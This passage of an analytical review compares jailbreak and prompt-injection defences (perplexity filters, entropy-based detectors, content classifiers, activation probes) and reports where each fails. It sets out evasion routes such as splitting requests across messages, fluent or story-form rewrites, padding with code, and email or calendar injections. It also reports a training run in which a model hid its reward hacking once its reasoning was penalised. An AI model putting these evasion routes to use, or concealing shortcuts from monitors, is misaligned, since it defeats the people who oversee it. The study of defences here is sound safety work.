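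The study's weak point is that it counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automatic toxicity scores for both the user and the assistant were high enough. A polite request for dangerous information could therefore count as normal, while an obscene joke that the chatbot played along with could count as a jailbreak. Such mislabelling would blur any real difference between the two groups. Many of the conversations were also with older chatbots, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

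### Six defences against 100 public prompts

The 2026 audit avoided this problem by starting from known jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including forums, code repositories and academic papers, and added some of their own. They tested the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which people can run on their own computers without a provider's moderation. A safety classifier labeled whether each answer complied with the harmful request, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

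Before inspecting the data, the researchers wrote down what each of six defences assumes about attacks and what the results should look like if that assumption is false. This kept them from fitting their explanations to the results. For the perplexity filter, they predicted almost no detections at any threshold.

Five of the defences faced the single-message prompts. These are the average success rates of the jailbreaks across the six models:

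| Defence | What it assumes about an attack | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks it | 15.2 |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes it | 13.2 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hiding some words and refilling them removes it | 10.7 |
| Semantic Smoothing | Paraphrasing breaks it | 16.0 |
| Perplexity filter | Its text is unusually surprising | 11.5 |

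None of the five defenses gave consistent protection. Erase-and-Check deleted up to half of each prompt, about 200 tokens on average, and its safety check gave the same verdict on every shortened version of any given prompt. This is some evidence that the harm is not confined to one part of the prompt.

The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence than the number of records suggests, because they come from running the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds. A prompt that doesn't exceed the lowest threshold can't exceed a higher one, and its perplexity under a fixed scoring model doesn't depend on which model will answer it. The records are therefore equivalent to roughly 100 independent tests, and zero detections in 100 tests would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

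The successful jailbreaks were also concentrated in two models. Without a defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-r1, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The published rates imply that Phi-4 and Granite account for 315 of the 346 successes in the filter test. The other 31 came from Gemma and DeepSeek, which had refused every prompt without a defence. A filter that flags nothing can't make a model less safe, so these successes probably reflect chance variation between runs. Differences of a few points between the defences in the table may also be due to chance.

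### The audit's unusual filter

Pratap and colleagues present their filter as a test of the method that Alon and Kamfonas proposed in 2023, which works best with a perplexity threshold of about 1,000. But they ran a "token-ratio detector" with a sliding window of ten tokens and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. They don't define the ratio. Presumably the filter compares the perplexity of a window with some baseline, such as the perplexity of the whole prompt.

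If so, it is surprising that the filter detected nothing at a threshold of 2, because ordinary prose should exceed it often. If the surprisals of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5, averages over ten independent tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.8. A rise of 0.7 doubles the perplexity, so about one window in five would reach the threshold. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, so nearly all of them should have triggered the filter at least once. Either the ratio means something else or the implementation had a fault.

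The audit also reports that a token-ratio heuristic filtered another 803 records "without any above-threshold signal", but doesn't explain how that differs from the detector firing. It publishes no perplexity figures to support its stronger claim that the jailbreaks were more predictable than harmless prompts. The prediction of near-zero detection was almost certain to hold, because the audit's definition of these jailbreaks requires ordinary perplexity. On its own, the result of zero detections is weak evidence about perplexity filters in general.

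A more conventional filter gave the same result. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of systems that screen prompts and answers for jailbreaks, computed the perplexity of whole prompts under Llama-2-7B. It set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plain harmful requests, much as Jain and colleagues had done. All 1,000 human-written jailbreaks passed the filter. So did every prompt from seven other kinds of attack, including disguised requests, prompts written by other language models and attacks spread over several messages. The filter blocked only prompts with nonsense suffixes, and it let 62% of those through. On average, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time without the filter and 23.9% with it.

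One of the seven kinds consisted of harmful requests in Bengali. Llama-2 was trained mostly on English, but it may split Bengali words into many small tokens, most of them easy to predict from the ones before, which would keep the average surprisal low. If so, writing in a less common language can lower perplexity as well as raise it, depending on how the scoring model divides words into tokens.

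*SelfGrader* (2026) reports the same figures for human-written jailbreaks and nonsense suffixes, apparently from the same set-up, and attributes the filter's failure to a threshold calibrated with outside data. A lower threshold would probably have caught a few more jailbreaks but blocked many more harmless prompts. The filters that Jain and colleagues calibrated in this way already blocked too many harmless prompts.

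The detector that *SelfGrader* proposes also uses token probabilities. It asks a model to score how harmful a prompt is and reads the probability the model gives to each possible score. Only 1.3% of the human-written jailbreaks passed it. Token probabilities can therefore help detect a fluent jailbreak when they come from a model's judgement of the prompt's meaning rather than from the prompt's wording.

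### Requests spread over several messages

A system that scores harmfulness can still miss an attack if it scores the wrong unit of text. The audit's sixth defence, a sequential monitor, scored the conversation after every turn, added up the evidence and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which the attacker split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. The monitor caught 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks, or 12%. It also flagged 15% of the conversations that didn't end in a jailbreak, so the same number of alarms raised at random would have caught slightly more jailbreaks.

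Splitting the request also overcame most of the models' own safety training. DeepSeek-r1, which had refused all 100 single-message prompts, complied in 75.7% of these conversations. OLMo-3.1 had the lowest rate, at 5.0%.

Pooling the six models may make the monitor look worse than it was. It raised alarms in 26.8% of conversations with Gemma, which rarely complied with jailbreaks, but in only 12.7% of those with DeepSeek. This difference alone raises the false alarm rate and lowers the detection rate in the combined figures, even if the monitor did slightly better than chance on each model. The audit doesn't report detection rates for individual models.

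The 12% also applies to only one version of the monitor. The original work on sequential monitors reported a defence success rate of 93% on its own benchmark, where the individual steps were more suspicious. It didn't specify how to combine the evidence from each step, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a rule. A keyword-matching program, which judges the form of a text much as perplexity does, scored half of the conversations, and a language model scored the other half. The published results combine the two, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the keyword program ignoring meaning and how much from the language model misjudging it.

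Even a good scorer will miss a jailbreak split into harmless questions if it scores only the latest message, because the purpose becomes clear only from all the questions together. The monitor must work out where the conversation is heading before the model gives the last piece of the answer.

### Readable instructions in emails and calendars

Readable text also gets past perplexity filters in indirect prompt injection. An injected instruction may look even more innocent than a jailbreak, since a request to forward information is normal in an email. The request is harmful only because it comes from the attacker rather than the user.

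Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025). One attack method, Beam Search, produced nonsense strings, and two others, TAP and Actor Critic, produced readable ones. On Gemini 1.5, the filter caught most of the nonsense strings and none of the readable ones.

In the tests on Gemini 2.0, the instructions were hidden in a calendar event and told the model to leak the user's passport number. DeepMind set the filter to flag 1% of harmless content. These are the success rates of the best string from each method, in percent:

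| Attack | Text | No defence | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Readable | 100.0 | 99.8 | 62.4 |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 96.8 | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| Beam Search | Nonsense | 98.6 | 97.8 | 68.0 |

The filter made almost no difference to TAP, even though nobody designed TAP's strings to evade it. It seems to have done more against Actor Critic, which is odd, since it had caught none of that method's strings on Gemini 1.5. The filter scores only the injected content, so it should block a given string either every time or never. The 65.4% may therefore be the rate for the best string that passed, after the filter blocked some better ones.

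TAP and Beam Search did worse when adapted to the filter. DeepMind suspects that the filter gave the attacks a poor signal to optimise, so they missed strings that would have worked. This doesn't help the defender, because an attacker can use the unadapted versions.

Ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information cut the highest success rate to 5.8% for unadapted attacks and 10.8% for adaptive ones. DeepMind cautions that such a warning could also stop users from sharing information when they want to.

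### Adding up small rises in uncertainty

Perplexity filters do poorly on readable text partly because they average surprisal, so a long run of slightly unusual tokens has little effect. At ICML 2026, Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented a surface statistic that adds up these small deviations instead. It is designed for newer adversarial suffixes, which are optimised to be readable.

The CPD Online method uses the entropy of the model's predictions, which is the expected surprisal of the next token. An optimiser searching for a suffix that is readable and also produces a harmful answer needs options, and it has the most where many continuations are plausible. Entropy is high at those positions even if the token the optimiser picks is a likely one. A suffix could therefore have ordinary perplexity and still raise the entropy.

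The method first needs a standard for what is normal. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. The model's entropies over the system prompt give a median $\hat{\mu}$ and a typical distance from that median, $\hat{\sigma}$. The method then converts the entropy $H_t$ at each token of the user's message into a standardised value:

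$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

Next it keeps a running total $W_t$, which starts at zero and can't fall below it:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

The constant $k$ slows the total's growth and is zero in the main tests. When the total reaches a threshold $h$, the method raises an alarm and estimates that the suffix began just after the total was last zero. Statisticians call this kind of running total a CUSUM, and the audit's sequential monitor used the same rule to add up evidence.

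Suppose the median entropy is 2, the typical distance is 1 and the threshold is 10. A request of four tokens with entropies of 1.2, 2.9, 1.5 and 1.8 gives running totals of 0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. A readable suffix follows, with an entropy of 2.6 at every token. Each token adds 0.6, so the total passes 10 at the 17th token of the suffix. If the optimiser picked tokens with a surprisal of 2, the suffix would have a perplexity of only 7.4, and no perplexity filter would flag it. A single token with an entropy of 6 would add only 4, and the total would soon fall if the entropies after it were below the median.

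The method only approximates where the suffix began. In the example, the total was last zero at the first token, so the method would place the start at the second token instead of the fifth.

### Results on suffixes matched for perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the method on 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five families of attack. One family was the nonsense suffixes of 2023, and three of the others were built to read naturally. The 1,012 harmless prompts came from a multilingual collection of questions and a collection of general instructions, with perplexities chosen to match those of three of the attack families. Whole-prompt perplexity was therefore bound to fail. The fairer comparison is with windowed perplexity, for which they report the best of five window sizes on each model. These are the AUROCs:

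| Scoring model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The study's headline result is for LLaMA-2-7B, the model on which the new method gained most. The method's average AUROC over the six models was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for windowed perplexity. All six models were old by 2026.

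The gain came from adding up the deviations rather than from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues accumulated surprisal in the same way on LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROC rose to 0.92. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives a natural baseline for it. If surprisal works better, the readable suffixes must still have been slightly more surprising than ordinary text, token after token. An attacker who removed that difference might defeat both versions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues didn't test attacks adapted to the new method.

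Prompt length may explain part of the result, because a running total has more chances to drift upwards in a long text, even a harmless one. If the standardised entropies of harmless tokens were independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest total would average roughly 12 over 100 tokens and 25 over 400. The study matched its harmless prompts to the attacks by perplexity but not by length. If the attacks were longer, as a request with a suffix often is, some of the separation would come from length alone. Raising $k$ to 0.5 reduces the drift, but it lowered the method's F1 score on every model, and on both Vicuna models the score fell below that of windowed perplexity.

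The advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold on some attack families and tested it on a family they had left out. With $k$ at zero, the new method's F1 scores in this test were 0.01 to 0.02 lower than those of windowed perplexity.

In a separate test on three of the families, with thresholds chosen for the best F1 score, the method caught 83% to 84% of attacks but also flagged 18% to 29% of harmless prompts. Windowed perplexity flagged 37% to 99% of them. If 4% of prompts were attacks, about five in six of the new method's flags would be wrong even at the 18% false-positive rate.

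### Jailbreaks without a suffix

All of these attacks append a suffix to a request, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues limit their claims to suffix attacks. They did not test attacks placed before the request, instructions hidden in emails and web pages, or fluent jailbreaks without a suffix, such as the role-play prompts in the 2026 audit.

There is little reason to expect the method to work on role-play. It relies on finding a point where the text changes from a normal request into something else, and a story written as a whole may have no such point. Fiction might raise the entropy throughout, because a story can continue in many ways, but a harmless story would raise it just as much.

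This limit affects Alshaalan and Rodrigues's proposal to use the method to choose which prompts a compute-intensive safety classifier should check. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, the method reduced the number of checks by up to 42% with almost no change in F1 score. But every attack in the stream had a suffix. In real traffic, the unchecked prompts would probably include fluent jailbreaks without a suffix, some of which the classifier would have caught.

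## Monitors that read meaning or a model's internal activity

Perplexity filters miss fluent jailbreaks because they don't evaluate the request itself. Two other kinds of monitor come closer to doing so. A safety classifier, usually a language model trained for this purpose, judges whether a prompt or reply is harmful. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the answering model's internal numerical states instead of text. Both are much better than perplexity at catching fluent jailbreaks, but they have some of the same problems in a different form.

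### Six content filters against jailbreaks

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran six filters on jailbreak prompts and the replies to them. They collected 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They then disguised the harmful requests with ten published jailbreak methods and sent them to seven models, most of which were old by 2026.

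LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation service are classifiers trained on categories of harmful content. PromptGuard and InjecGuard learned to recognise prompts that look like attacks. The study also asked o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, to judge the text. GradSafe works differently, by examining how a model's parameters would have to change to make it comply. In the table, the first two columns of figures give percentages for undisguised requests, and the last is an average over the eight jailbreak methods tried on GPT-4-Turbo:

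| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Jailbreak prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96 | 6 | 76 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77 | 5 | 57 |
| o3 | 99 | 14 | 97 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 | 40 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 | 69 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | over 99 |

PromptGuard also flagged every harmless request, so its detection rate here doesn't show that it can tell jailbreaks from harmless requests. o3 did much better, catching nearly all the jailbreaks, including readable ones of the kind that pass a perplexity filter. LlamaGuard caught about a fifth fewer requests when they were disguised, so a classifier that reads content still depends partly on how that content is presented.

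A filter that misses a harmful prompt can still catch the harmful reply. One jailbreak method hid the wording of the request so well that OpenAI's service caught only 1% of the prompts, but the service caught 53% of the replies. The method succeeded 54% of the time, so the service may have caught most of the harmful answers. The reply figures for other methods are harder to interpret because a filter has nothing to catch when the model refuses.

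Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated the danger of jailbreaks by testing models without filters. That seems right for attacks designed against an unfiltered model, as most of the ones they tried were. Their results are weaker evidence about attackers who know the filter is there. Some of the published figures are also wrong. For one method, OpenAI's service caught 57% of prompts, so at most 43% can have passed both checks, but the study reports 50%.

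The false alarms often involved words such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" in harmless requests, for instance a request for a poem about the Holocaust. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters still react to surface patterns. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, though, so the false-positive rates of 5% to 14% don't measure how often the filters would wrongly flag ordinary traffic. A few labels are also debatable. One request labeled harmless asks how to access a cash machine remotely, and a cautious human moderator might have flagged it too.

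Monitors that judge content vary widely in speed and cost. LlamaGuard took 0.028 seconds per sample to check both the prompt and the reply, while o3 took 7.2 seconds and cost about one US cent, so few services could afford to run o3 on every message.

### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier needs examples of what to block, but real dangerous requests are scarce. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic generates them. The developers write a list of rules, called a constitution, that defines which kinds of content to allow and which to block. The example constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers in every category.

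Next, programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The developers add ordinary harmless text and fine-tune two language models on all of it. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as it is generated. After each token, the second model estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate passes a threshold. When the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and retrain the models.

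For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. About 183 were active, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model.

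The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes the result much less impressive, because a monitor can stop more jailbreaks by refusing more of everything. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. On an automated set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations, and computation rose by 23.7%. But the people who attacked the prototype had not attacked this version. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, mentions a bug bounty in which someone found a universal jailbreak, presumably in a later round of testing.

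Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry. Perplexity filters also burden some groups, such as programmers, more than others, but they react to unusual wording. This classifier reacts to the subject, so it causes chemists trouble even when their wording is ordinary.

The most successful testers mainly either reworded questions until they seemed innocent or drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough of what the graders were looking for. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. If so, an attacker who makes a request look innocent to a classifier that reads meaning may have to ask for something less useful. A perplexity filter doesn't create this problem, because the attacker can make a jailbreak more fluent without changing the request.

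The two classifiers worked separately, and later attacks exploited this. Some scattered a request through a longer prompt, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. They also measured how much such disguises reduced the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in plain language, but 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Since the drop depended on the disguise, attackers may find one that reduces accuracy less.

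### How an activation probe works

To produce each token, a language model passes the text through a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. The monitor can read these lists with little extra computation, because the model already computes them to answer.

The simplest probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and averages over the tokens. If $h_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ at a chosen layer, $w$ the list of weights and $n$ the number of tokens, the score and the resulting probability of harm are

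$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f+b)}}$$

where $b$ is a constant. Suppose that each token had only two activations and that the weights were 2 and −1. A token with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 2.5, and one with activations of 0.2 and 0.4 would score 0. The average is 1.25, and if $b$ is −1 the probability comes out at about 0.56. Real models have thousands of activations per token in each layer.

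Training sets the weights. Developers collect texts and label each one harmful ($\ell_i = 1$) or harmless ($\ell_i = 0$). They run the model on all of them and store the activations. A program then adjusts $w$ and $b$ in small steps to minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\ell_i \ln p_i + (1-\ell_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

which is the total surprisal of the correct labels under the probe. The language model itself doesn't change.

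Perplexity uses only the last layer's output probabilities, whereas a probe can use anything the earlier layers represent, including what the text is about. But a probe learns whatever separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. If all the harmful examples are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, the probe may learn to detect computer security rather than harm. Developers therefore add harmless texts about computer security, as they do for classifiers.

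A probe is also specific to one model. Activations mean something different in a new model, so developers have to retrain the probe, much as they have to change a perplexity threshold when they switch scoring models.

### Long prompts bring back the averaging problem

The simple probe averages its scores over tokens, as perplexity does, so a long stretch of harmless text can likewise mask a short harmful request. If a harmful request of 20 tokens scores 5 per token and the 1,980 tokens of ordinary code around it score −1 each, the average is −0.94 and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

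Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured the effect. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, a hard subject because defenders ask about the same things. Training used only fairly short texts. Some of the tests hid a short attack in a prompt filled with program code almost to the model's limit of about a million tokens. Others spread the attack over several messages, or had a language model rewrite each request as a story. These are the results for four monitors, in percent:

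| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

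The averaging probe missed almost every long attack. Taking the highest value of a moving average fixed that, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Windowed perplexity has the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected passes the activations through a small neural network, which also learns how much weight to give each token. It then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The probe worked well on long prompts, although it was trained on short texts. Training another kind of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but multiplied the training cost by 22.

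So windows can largely fix the averaging problem, but unfamiliar kinds of attack are harder to deal with. The selected probe matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks but missed about twice as many of the attacks in conversations and stories (last two rows of the table). Its training data included some conversations but no stories. Kramár and colleagues suggest that large language models cope better with new kinds of input because they are more general.

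This is also some evidence against the claim in Anthropic's summary that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. Over 40% of the stories in the Gemini test got past the probe, even though they did not target it and a model wrote each one in a single attempt, without seeing the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and other researchers have defeated probes too.

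The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. On a combined measure of error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, it scored 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most services, the savings would justify the higher error, and Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini.

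### A probe first, then a classifier

A service can use both monitors, letting the probe settle the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The saving is clear, but the error estimates are uncertain enough that the ranking could change.

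Cunningham and colleagues built a similar system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their probe reads every layer of the model and gives a score after every token, so it can interrupt an answer. Scoring every token complicates training because the labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those paragraphs.

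They dealt with this in two ways. First, they smoothed the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. Second, they gave each position $t$ in a training text a weight that depends on its smoothed score $\bar z_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ at 1, the paper's setting, a position that scores −4 next to one that scores 2 gets only 0.25% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weights heavily penalize any confident alarm. A probe trained with neither technique let more attacks through than one trained with either, and using both worked best.

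On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier made less correlated errors than two classifiers did. However, the recordings were of earlier attacks, so nobody had designed them to get past the probe.

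In the finished system the probe watches every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. The classifier then reads those, and a weighted average of the two scores decides. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three earlier designs:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per million attempts | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
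| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The clearest gain is the drop in compute. The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The gain in security is less certain. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work on the last system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The last system is probably at least as secure as the first, but one failure is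 too few to estimate how much more secure it is.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38 points from 2025. Against the first system in the table, which the same team tested in 2026, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less. We also don't know how many of the refusals were mistakes. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 exchanges in a million. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information, and the system caught them all, 400 of those 500 refusals would still be false alarms. Most users could tolerate that, because few would ever see a false alarm, but it would be a poor basis for banning anybody.

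### When training changes what the monitor reads

These tests all involve an outsider trying to get past a monitor. A monitor can also lose its value because of how developers train the model it watches.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking, or taking a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

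*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

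Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though its behaviour got worse. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the total rose from 100 to 126, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

AI-text detectors fail in the same way when someone uses their score as a training target. A monitor that reads meaning is no safer than perplexity, because it too has only the text to work from. A probe reads the model's internal activity, so it might have detected the silent shortcuts, though the report's figures don't test that. But if developers trained a model to lower the probe's score, the model could presumably learn to represent the same plans in a form the probe misses. In practice, developers can avoid this problem by not using the monitor in training. Google does not penalise what its models write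 in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why.

### Where a cheap statistical check still helps

When a good probe is available, perplexity looks like a poor way to choose which prompts to examine more closely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report in their abstract that using sequential changes in entropy to decide when to call LlamaGuard, a secondary use of their detector, avoided 17% to 22% of the calls. Anthropic's probe keeps about 94% of traffic from reaching its classifier. The two figures come from different traffic and different classifiers, but the gap is very large.

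A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company building on somebody else's model usually lacks. Such a company could compute perplexity with a small model of its own, but that isn't necessarily faster than having a model such as LlamaGuard judge the content. NVIDIA's perplexity checks took an average of 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor, while LlamaGuard took 28 milliseconds in tests by Xin and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the hardware was probably different. A statistical check clearly takes little extra computation only when it reuses probabilities that the answering model has already computed.

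A perplexity check can't make the system less secure if a high score sends a prompt to the classifier or blocks it, and a low score changes nothing. But if a low score lets a prompt skip the classifier, any fluent jailbreak can skip it too. A high threshold flags few harmless prompts. At the 0.04% false-positive rate that NVIDIA reports, a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would send about 40 of them to the classifier.

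A perplexity filter may help the other monitors most when the text is strange. Attackers can optimise a suffix against a classifier as well as against the model it protects, and the test set that Alshaalan and Rodrigues used includes nonsense suffixes built to get past LlamaGuard. A classifier may mislabel such a string if its training data had nothing similar, while a perplexity filter can flag the string as improbable without training examples. If both are in place, an attacker would have to find a string that gets past the classifier and also reads like ordinary text, which leaves far fewer strings to choose from.

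## What the two problems share and where they differ

AI-text detectors and jailbreak filters both use perplexity, but they look for unrelated things. Detectors flag text when its perplexity is low, while jailbreak filters flag prompts when it is high.

| | AI-text detector | Jailbreak filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Text that a machine wrote | Prompts that get a model to produce what it should refuse |
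| Suspicious perplexity | Low | High |
| What moves a true case into the normal range | Synonym swaps, back-translation, looser sampling, fine-tuning | A suffix search that also favours fluency, a long harmless text around the suffix, ordinary language |
| Innocent text it flags | Simple or conventional prose, famous texts, human writing that a model has tidied up | Very short messages, program code, error logs, web addresses, some less common languages |
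| What makes a flag correct | How the text came about | What the prompt asks for |

The two methods also mostly flag different people by mistake. A student who writes plain English may be wrongly flagged by an AI-text detector but will seldom trigger a jailbreak filter. The reverse is true for a programmer who pastes error logs into a chatbot.

### A by-product of the thing sought

In both problems, perplexity is a by-product of how the text was produced. It is often low in AI-written text because language models usually generate likely tokens, and high in some jailbreaks because their suffixes came from a search that didn't optimize for fluency. But a model can also write unpredictable text, and a harmful prompt can use ordinary wording.

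Perplexity can therefore change while a passage remains machine-written or a prompt remains a jailbreak. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), one pass through the paraphraser DIPPER raised the average perplexity of machine-written passages from 5.2 to 7.7, while accuracy on a question-answering benchmark stayed at 97%, which suggests that the content survived. Jailbreaks can similarly avoid high perplexity by using ordinary language, and the filter in the 2026 audit flagged none of these.

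Ordinary variation in subject, genre, length and vocabulary also changes perplexity, often by more than the difference a detector is meant to find.

A by-product such as unusual perplexity can be a useful signal despite false alarms, as long as the thing being detected rarely occurs without it. Its usefulness then depends on how much someone must give up to remove it. For AI text they give up little, since translating the text into another language and back can be enough. Nonsense suffixes were harder to disguise at first, because the early searches could rarely make a suffix both fluent and effective. Later search methods reduced that trade-off, and people who write jailbreaks by hand never faced it.

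### Meaning and authorship

Whether a request is harmful depends largely on its meaning, so a monitor that understands the request can often tell. But understanding a text isn't enough to tell whether a person or a program wrote it, because that depends on how the text was produced. "The meeting starts at nine" means the same thing either way.

The two problems overlap, because judging whether a prompt is harmful sometimes depends on who is asking or where the text came from, as well as what it means. A chemistry question can come from a teacher or from someone planning an attack, and an instruction hidden in an email may be harmful only because the user didn't write it. With emails, the system often has information about the source because it fetched the message itself.

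Understanding a text can also help a reader tell whether AI wrote it when it contains clues, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. In *Frontier models need only one text*, more capable models were better at recognising AI writing. But even a capable reader relies on differences between human and machine writing, and those differences may disappear.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved how well the best possible detector can do when the two kinds of text are similar. The proof uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts:

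$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) = \max_E \left|P_M(E) - P_H(E)\right|$$

Here $M$ is the distribution of machine text, $H$ is the distribution of human text, and $E$ is any set of texts. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

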